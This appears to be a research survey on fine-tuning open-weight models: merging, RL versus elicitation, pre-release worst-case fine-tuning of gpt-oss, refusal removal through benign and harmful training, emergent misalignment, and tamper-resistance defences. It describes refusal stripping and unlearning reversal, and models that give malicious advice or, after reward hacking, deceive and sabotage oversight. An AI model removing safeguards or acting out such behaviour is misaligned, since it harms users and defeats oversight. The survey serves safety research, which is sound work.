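The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change to keep. Suppose a weight starts at 0.10, and one person's training raises it to 0.14 while another's lowers it to 0.08. With both λs at 1, the merged weight is 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.12. Merging takes no training and hardly any computation, and it can combine a model tuned for medicine with one tuned for German. It normally requires models that have the same architecture and descend from the same model. Where their changes conflict, the result can be worse than either of the models merged, so whoever merges them has to test it.

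### Small models that beat large ones

Hendriks's tuned models had to run a metro ticket machine. They read the system's rules, called tools to find routes and fares, and controlled what the machine displayed. On 238 test cases kept out of training, the 4-billion-weight model scored 91.3% on automatically checked measures. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 90.6% and 90.0%. The small model takes up 2.6 GB after quantisation, so it would fit inside the machine.

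Fine-tuning explains only part of this result. The same 4-billion-weight model scored about 89.3% before fine-tuning, and a simple program with no language model scored 84.6%. Hendriks found that software settings alone could shift a comparison between two models by 2.7 points, which is more than the fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-5.6. The result is therefore better evidence that a small model can match a leading one on a narrow task than that it can beat one.

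The benefit was also smaller for larger models. Fine-tuning raised the 2-billion-weight model's score by 7.0 points but lowered the 27-billion-weight model's score by 0.9. The training examples came from untuned Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion weights, so the largest fine-tuned model probably had little to learn from them.

*KARL* (2026), from the data and AI company Databricks, reports a much larger gain. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model, to search a collection of documents and write reports on biomedical questions. They then tested it on that task and five others.

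| Task | GLM-4.5-Air | After training on biomedical reports | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical reports | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.9 |
| Finding an entity from several clues | 44.7 | 42.2 | 75.9 |
| Calculations from financial reports | 72.7 | 68.3 | 83.0 |
| Technical instructions from documentation | 52.9 | 56.7 | 61.4 |
| Complete lists from an encyclopedia | 45.9 | 50.8 | 58.6 |
| Facts from internal company notes | 33.4 | 37.5 | 46.1 |
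| **Average** | **52.6** | **56.8** | **67.5** |

The tuned model beat Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the best hosted models, on the task it was trained for, but lost to it on all the others. Databricks generated the training questions from the same document collection as the test, using a few test questions as patterns and removing close copies. That probably helped the model, though a company would also train on questions from its own documents. Training on two of the tasks together raised the average score to 58.9. When that version combined ten attempts at each question, it matched Claude's average of 67.5 and cost about a third less per question.

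### Created or drawn out?

A developer could measure a model's limits before release by trying hard enough to elicit its abilities, provided that fine-tuning only draws out abilities the model already has. If fine-tuning creates new abilities, no amount of prompting the released version would reveal everything a fine-tuned version could do.

Some of the best evidence that fine-tuning draws out abilities a model already has comes from small training sets. In the s1 project of early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning, for 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 8 to 15. A thousand examples are hardly enough to teach a model mathematics from scratch. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes such results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Supervised fine-tuning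 on enough text can also teach new material, however, so the paper goes too far when it adds that no post-training can supply what pretraining left out.

The argument over reinforcement learning depends largely on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts, and is almost certain to solve it within 1,000. If training raises its success rate per attempt to 50%, the model becomes fifty times more likely to solve the problem on a single attempt, but its chance of solving it within 1,000 attempts barely changes.

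Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models did better when given many. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before such training and right afterwards. Given up to 64 attempts, the model solved all 29 even before the training. That somewhat overstates its ability, since a model with 64 attempts can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning.

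In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with the versions they started from, using physics and mathematics problems. When output length was tightly limited, most of the change came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. With enough room to finish, the trained models were mainly more reliable. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points of the gain, and only about five of the 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved held up on closer checking. However, all 20 had started from models that could already reason at length, so there may have been less to teach them.

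Sometimes a user can draw out an ability without any training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, made the base model Olmo-3-7B start every answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% scored by the version trained with reinforcement learning. In Olmo's training data, 83% of the artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning began with "Okay". When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the data and retrained the model, starting answers with "Chicken" worked too.

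The trick works less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried it with a 4-billion-weight Qwen base model on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.0% to 19.3%, and starting the answer with "Alright" recovered about a third of that gain. They then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected only about 4% of tokens but raised the score to 18.4%. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning but needed the trained model for a few decisions.

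The best evidence that fine-tuning can create new abilities comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on puzzles about rewriting strings of letters by fixed rules, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems whose step-by-step solutions were often too long for the space allowed. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several permitted steps into one valid shortcut. The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

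*PRISM* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-weight model learned to solve programming problems it had failed in all 16 of its first attempts. This is a weaker case because 16 failures don't rule out an ability that appears once in a hundred tries.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a sensible way to reconcile these results. If a model already produces complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them frequent. A model that has the component skills but hardly ever combines them can learn to do so, as long as some attempts succeed. In Qu's experiments, models that had mastered every component still learned nothing when they never produced a full solution, but a modest number of worked examples was enough for learning to begin. If the components themselves are missing, the model must first learn them from examples. Qu tested this only on artificial tasks with three small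 models, but the explanation fits the other studies well. The mathematics results mostly come from models that had seen a great deal of mathematics, while Abdulsalam and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their model could not yet solve.

A model's reliability matters less when attempts are easy to repeat. Someone searching for software flaws on their own computer can run a weak model a thousand times and keep what works. A person following laboratory instructions cannot test a thousand versions, so fine-tuning that turned a rare success into a reliable one would help them greatly, even if it added no new ability.

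### What a model forgets

Training on one task can make a model worse at others, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The training changes weights that the old abilities also use, and nothing in the new data corrects those changes. In the Databricks results, the model gained 19 points on biomedical reports but lost 4.4 on financial calculations. Forgetting can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

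Supervised fine-tuning tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared them on a 3-billion-weight Qwen model learning to answer science questions. The supervised version learned faster but lost more of its earlier ability. One explanation is that supervised training makes the model copy everything about an example, including its style, while reinforcement learning rewards any answer that passes a check. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a very simple model that produces a single token, that copying style can disrupt old answers even when every new example is correct.

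To limit the loss of existing abilities during fine-tuning, trainers can use a lower learning rate, which *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes as a partial fix, or mix some of the original training data into the new set. The developers of Jupiter-N could mix in such data, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), because NVIDIA had published the post-training data for the model they started from. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish theirs, but a trainer can have the original model generate substitute examples. If the fine-tuning used an adapter, the user can also switch it off to get the original model back.

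Forgetting gives little protection against misuse, because a person who wants a model for one harmful purpose can accept that it has become worse at other tasks.

### Fine-tuning a model before release to find its worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy for harmful work in biology and hacking, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

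OpenAI researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. They then trained it to answer specialist biology questions using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security competition challenges. They compared the results in both areas with OpenAI's o3, using a version without refusals for biology. They also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

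Fine-tuning raised scores substantially on many biology tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version passed the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

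Training hardly improved the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the exercises on simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses that more security training did not fix, such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

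OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach "High", its internal threshold for a serious increase in risk, and published the weights. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method beforehand. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented, the exception being a request for clear criteria. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore compare the model's scores with o3's but can't check how close it came to "High".

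Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar study on Inkling, alongside its own safety tests and tests by four outside organisations. It suppressed refusals in some versions of the model to estimate what Inkling could do without safeguards. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The study is harder to assess than OpenAI's because the company describes its findings without giving scores. Suppressing refusals also shows only what a model can already do. If the company did not also train those versions in the dangerous subjects, it tested less than OpenAI did.

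Even a thorough study of this kind gives only a lower bound on the worst case, the highest score that any possible modification could produce, because a developer can try only some modifications. Wallace and colleagues list several things they left out or did on a small scale. Their training sets were limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model simple tools, although other teams have done better by dividing work among several agents. They also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, and doing so might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. The extra methods they tried for hacking, including supervised fine-tuning, added at most four points.

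An attacker also has more time than the developer. METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, whereas people can keep modifying the weights for years, using methods invented after release. OpenAI also left out the possibility that a well-funded biology company could retrain the model extensively for its own research and publish the result, which others could then misuse. Tse and colleagues still recommend fine-tuned tests before release, because tests of the unmodified model give an even lower estimate of what a modified model could do.

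The bound applies to test scores, not real-world harm. Most of OpenAI's biology tests measure harmless skills that a dangerous project would also need, so a high score doesn't establish that a novice could complete such a project. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not those models. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on such comparisons. If each release is slightly more dangerous than the last, the risk could become high without any single release standing out.

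## What fine-tuning does to refusals and other trained behaviour

Refusals are among the easiest things to remove from a released model. In its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI found it much easier to remove the model's refusals than to improve its hacking ability. People often weaken refusals by accident while training a model for something harmless. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer can also make a model malicious on unrelated subjects.

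### Why refusals are easier to undo than knowledge

A model generates each token in a reply based on the ones before it, so the first few tokens largely determine whether it refuses. The model usually continues as it began, refusing after "I cannot" and answering after the first step of an answer.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that post-training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In both Llama and Gemma, the chat model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's much more at the start of a reply than later on. Even a base model with no refusal training was likely to give a safe reply if the researchers began the reply for it with a refusal phrase.

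A small change in the weights can tip this choice. Suppose a model has only two possible openings, one that refuses and one that complies, and m is the refusing opening's score minus the complying one's. Then:

probability of refusing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m))

At m = 3, the model refuses 95% of the time. If training lowers m to −1, the model refuses 27% of the time, without having learned or forgotten anything about the subject of the request.

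A model's knowledge can't be turned off in the same way, and even unlearning often fails to remove it permanently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could weaken a model's refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. They warned that a company could weaken refusals this way without meaning to.

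The problem persists in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They gave each version 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether it complied. In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

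The type of training data made a large difference. The table covers seven of the models, each fine-tuned with adapters three times on each dataset.

| Training data | Versions with compliance up at least 10 points, out of 21 | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 21 | 22 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 18 | 22 |
| Coding instructions (Code-Alpaca) | 15 | 15 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3 | small |
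| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0 | small |

Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 general instructions, it began to lay out a plan, but after the same amount of training on mathematics problems, it still refused.

One likely reason is that instruction datasets pair many kinds of request with an immediate, helpful answer, and each example makes the model a little more likely to begin its reply by complying. Mathematics problems look less like the requests a model has learned to refuse, so the habit may carry over less. Cao and colleagues leave the cause open, and the type of data doesn't reliably predict the effect. Training on mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the result by as much as 26 points, so a company can't assume its own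 version is safe because somebody else's was.

Training all the weights weakened refusals more than training adapters did. Two models complied with 23% to 59% of harmful requests after adapter training on the instruction datasets, and with 41% to 84% after full fine-tuning.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. They measured how often models gave unsafe replies to harmful requests, and used the MMLU test to check general knowledge. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on general instructions.

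| Training | Unsafe replies (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| 100 examples, adapter | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| 5,000 examples, adapter | 44.8 | 65.3 |

Guo and colleagues understate the damage full fine-tuning did to general ability when they call it mild compared with the loss of refusals. With 5,000 examples, the model's MMLU score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so few people would want to use it even if it never refused. The adapter results are better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile. With 5,000 examples, the model kept about 92% of its MMLU margin above guessing, while its rate of unsafe replies rose sevenfold.

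Screening the training data helps only partly. Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of refusals on a minority of harmless examples that push the weights in directions that conflict with refusal. Guo and colleagues used two methods to pick the 100 examples with the least conflict. After fine-tuning on these sets, Llama gave unsafe replies to 53% and 67% of harmful requests, compared with 76% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

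On this test, the damage could be repaired with few examples. Ten examples of refusals brought unsafe replies down to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. A business that customises a model can therefore restore its refusals with little extra training, but only if it tests the customised version and notices that they have weakened.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

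A model that refuses less often may no longer represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still represent it but not act on it. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, so Cao and colleagues examined the models' activations.

They used a probe, a simple formula that combines a model's activations into a single score. They fitted it to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. For each version they calculated:

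separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) ÷ spread of the scores

They measured this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model's reply begins. The second comes slightly later because chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the request and the reply.

Measured at the end of the request, all 138 versions kept at least 97% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Measured just before the reply, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Harmless requests had not moved, but harmful ones had drifted towards the harmless side, and those that a model complied with had drifted furthest. In the weakened versions, the gap between the averages typically shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the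 spread grew by a factor of 1.30, leaving about 41% of the original separation (0.53 ÷ 1.30).

These results suggest that fine-tuning mostly disrupts the step between representing a request as harmful and starting to refuse it. They don't prove this, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Some of the distinction may also have been lost, since the weakened versions kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request when tested on requests from unfamiliar sources, where the probe was also less accurate.

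Guo and colleagues tried to establish the cause by copying activations from an original model into its fine-tuned version. Copying the final layer's activations restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This result does little to identify the cause, because those activations determine the next token almost by themselves, so copying them would transfer nearly any difference between two models.

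They also forced replies to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In a version of Llama that had received extra refusal training before being fine-tuned on harmless data, this cut unsafe replies from 60% to 2% without changing any weights. The model could evidently still continue a refusal when given its opening words, though it might have done the same in reply to a harmless request.

### Emergent misalignment

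In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

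Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals, which makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, because their model offered harmful advice to people who had asked innocent questions.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. So neither training on code nor the security flaws alone can explain the effect. It seems to depend on the model supplying flawed code to someone who had no reason to expect it.

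Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and also trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and insecure code had a weaker effect than either.

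Reinforcement learning can produce the same result. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned in many of the subjects they tried. The reward is only a score, so the model had no malicious text to copy.

The rate of misaligned answers varies considerably. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found rates of 17% to 35%, depending on the model and the subject of the training data. Domingues and colleagues, who tested eight open-weight models on 13 training sets, warn against comparing such figures across studies. Many studies use fewer than about fifty questions, and the rate can change with the questions, the judging model and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. The rate may also include answers that are bad only because training has made the model less competent.

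The researchers' own test has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. It leaves out items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice isn't showing a broad change when it gives more of it. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could still misbehave in very different ways. The rate barely rose in models trained on good answers to the same prompts, which is good evidence that the bad answers caused the change.

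Most of these training sets are artificial and consist largely or entirely of bad answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Training that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without making the model broadly malicious. A company that fine-tunes on ordinary business data is therefore much more likely to weaken a model's refusals than to cause emergent misalignment.

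### Why a narrow change can alter broad behaviour

Training adjusts the weights according to the average gradient over many examples. If a model is fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, an adjustment that helps with only one of them has little influence on that average, so each step favours adjustments that make all 6,000 answers more probable. A general tendency to act against the user's interests would make them all more probable. The model could instead learn to write insecure code and behave well otherwise, but then it would also have to learn when to misbehave.

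According to *Follow the Gradient*, later research supports this explanation. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data develop a similar internal representation of general misalignment, and this broad solution is more stable and gives a lower training loss than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a narrow solution, but found none that clearly kept the model better behaved while fitting the training data equally well.

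The broad tendency probably comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them malicious. Wang and colleagues looked for it in GPT-4o as follows:

1. They split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas.
2. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after training on bad answers.
3. They artificially strengthened or weakened each of these and watched how the model's answers changed.

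Of the ten features that had the most control over misalignment, the most influential corresponded to what the researchers call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Some of the reasoning models also mentioned such characters, including a "bad boy persona", while working out their answers.

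Other work suggests that the tendency exists before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations from before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would later get misaligned answers, even when the model had only been pretrained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when the researchers removed the persona's part of the activations during training, misalignment did not return during a second pass through the data.

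Giordani proposes a different cause in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), arguing that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* offers some support, finding that features linked to refusal and crisis response weakened while those linked to manipulation and sarcasm strengthened. But Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The loss of refusal training therefore can't be the whole explanation, although this version had still learned to be a helpful assistant and could have lost some of that. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled because researchers have tested each theory on different models and data.

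Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed it in a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, and that the examples didn't have to concern safety. Harmless data can therefore repair this problem, even though it can also weaken refusals. However, Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some remedies only hide the misalignment, leaving a model that passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains particular cues.

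### How much the loss of refusals matters

People have deliberately removed refusals from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200, and from large open-weight models within days of release, according to Adam Hadley in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this themselves, but they can download one of the thousands of derivatives that others have already made.

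Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, gave 27 models requests related to terrorism. Two were derivatives without safeguards, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of requests were fully refused, and about a third of the replies gave meaningful help. Changing the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Removing refusals therefore makes a model considerably more compliant, but someone who lies about their purpose can often get help from a model that still has them.

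Removing refusals can also make a model less capable. Hadley reports that some models perform measurably worse afterwards, and Guo and colleagues badly damaged Llama's general knowledge with full fine-tuning. This is poor protection against misuse, because OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals without such a loss, and Guo and colleagues did little damage when they trained adapters instead.

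Many people have ordinary reasons to want a model that refuses less. Hugging Face's security staff needed one to analyse the attack on their systems. Refusal training also makes models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. When Cao and colleagues gave the original models a set of such requests, the probe just before the reply, which roughly tracks a model's inclination to refuse, flagged 47% to 83% of them. Garcia and colleagues classified only a quarter of the applications they found for models that refuse less as explicitly malicious. The rest were not necessarily harmless, but a derivative's lack of refusals is weak evidence of its purpose.

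Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge or skills it lacks. The fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly fell short of o3 in biology and hacking, even with its refusals gone. British and American government institutes found a similar limit in Kimi K3, according to Hadley. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits, but on average it reached only step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Hadley expects models' dangerous knowledge to grow with each generation. If it does, losing the same refusals would matter more in later models.

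## Whether a model can be released so that it resists modification

No developer can publish weights that withstand unlimited further training, because someone with enough data and computing power could build a dangerous model from scratch. A safeguard in the weights can at best make modification harder. Tamper resistance refers to how much data, computing power and skill it takes to restore what the developer removed.

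Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, state the goal as two conditions, which in simplified form are:

loss of other abilities ≤ ε

highest score on the removed ability, after any attack within budget B ≤ τ

Here ε is the damage to useful abilities that the developer will accept, and τ is the highest score the developer considers safe. The second condition covers every attack the budget allows and every way of asking the question, because an attacker needs only one that works. The tests used public models with up to 8 billion weights, and none of the methods tested met both conditions.

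Developers can try to make a model resist modification by changing it after pretraining, or by filtering the pretraining data so that the model never learns dangerous material.

### Defences added after pretraining

When a model reads text on the unwanted subject, RMU, a common unlearning method, trains it to push its activations towards a random direction, so that later layers receive noise. On other text, training keeps the activations close to their original values. Circuit breaking is similar, but uses adapters to turn the unwanted activations at right angles to their original direction.

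Other methods, such as TAR, train the model against simulated tampering:

1. The software fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples for a few steps.
2. It measures how harmful the copy has become.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would have achieved less.
4. It trains on ordinary text as well, to preserve the model's other abilities.

These methods often leave the knowledge in place. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, such as the capital of Canada, and to name a wrong place if somebody removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. The researchers then had a weaker model suggest possible answers and asked the copies a yes-or-no question about each one. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the copies picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model.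 The copies clearly still had the facts, although an attacker would have gained little from this method, since the weaker model's own most frequent answer was right about as often.

Removing a skill proved no easier. Proud and Fram tried to use RMU, an unlearning method, to make Qwen3-8B worse at programming in Perl without harming its Python or Bash. When they edited a single layer, all five runs succeeded, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability. When they edited all 36 layers, the model broke down too abruptly to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods.

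### Why claims and independent tests differ

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues surveyed tests by other researchers and found that the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. The different units may explain part of the gap, since 300 steps at 16 examples per step is 4,800 examples. But they can't explain all of it, because many defences failed within dozens of steps.

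The choice of attack matters more, because whether fine-tuning succeeds depends on the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and a researcher who tries only a few combinations can easily miss one that works. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 models, mostly with 40 combinations of settings for each pairing, and scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that no longer works can look harmful without being useful to an attacker. All 21 models, including five with published defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74.

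They also showed that a weak test can make a defence look more effective than it is. They tuned a defence called Booster to protect Qwen3-8B against a mild attack of at most 64 steps, in which 2% of the training data was harmful. After this attack, the model's harmfulness was 0.07 with the defence and 0.56 without it. After a full-strength attack, the defended model's harmfulness was at least 0.82.

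A defence may also stop only the attack it was designed for. Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing after someone deletes the direction in the activations that refusals depend on. These models still refused 89% to nearly 100% of the time after that attack, while models with ordinary refusal training never refused. But eight steps of fine-tuning cut refusal rates to 20% or less in both groups.

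Some apparent resistance comes from damage to the model. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 by 0.12. But before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, while the original scored 45%. Roughly 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Rounding can also mislead testers, because it can undo an attack as well as unlearning. Proud and Fram attacked their Perl model using a very low learning rate, and found that saving the weights at 16 bits erased 82% of the recovered ability. When the learning rate was ten times higher, almost all of the recovered ability survived. A tester who tried only the lower rate could wrongly conclude that the defence had worked.

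### Keeping the knowledge out

Filtering has a better record. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter worked as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects.
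2. Software searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the others and rejected those that scored above a threshold.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two listed terms. A milder version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it reduced the share of documents filtered out from 9.4% to 5%.

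O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

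The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking. The attack ended at 10,000 steps, so the test did not measure how much training it would take to overcome the filtered models' resistance.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Filtering therefore has an advantage for businesses that customise models, because their harmless data is unlikely to teach a model specialised virology.

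The researchers also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and sometimes raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false documents exposed them to the subject.

### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at this, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But none of the defences, alone or combined, worked when the model was fine-tuned and then given the summary with each question.

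How much this matters depends on what the model adds. A person who has found the right paper can read it without a model's help. But human experts are better than novices at finding and interpreting papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is also worse at this when it searches the web.

Filtering also works best against dangers that depend on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Hacking draws on programming and on knowledge of how systems fail, which defenders need too, so a filter strict enough to prevent it could badly damage the model's ability to program. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. Filtering has been less effective against dispositions such as toxicity. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to make toxic, probably because rudeness takes no special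 knowledge.

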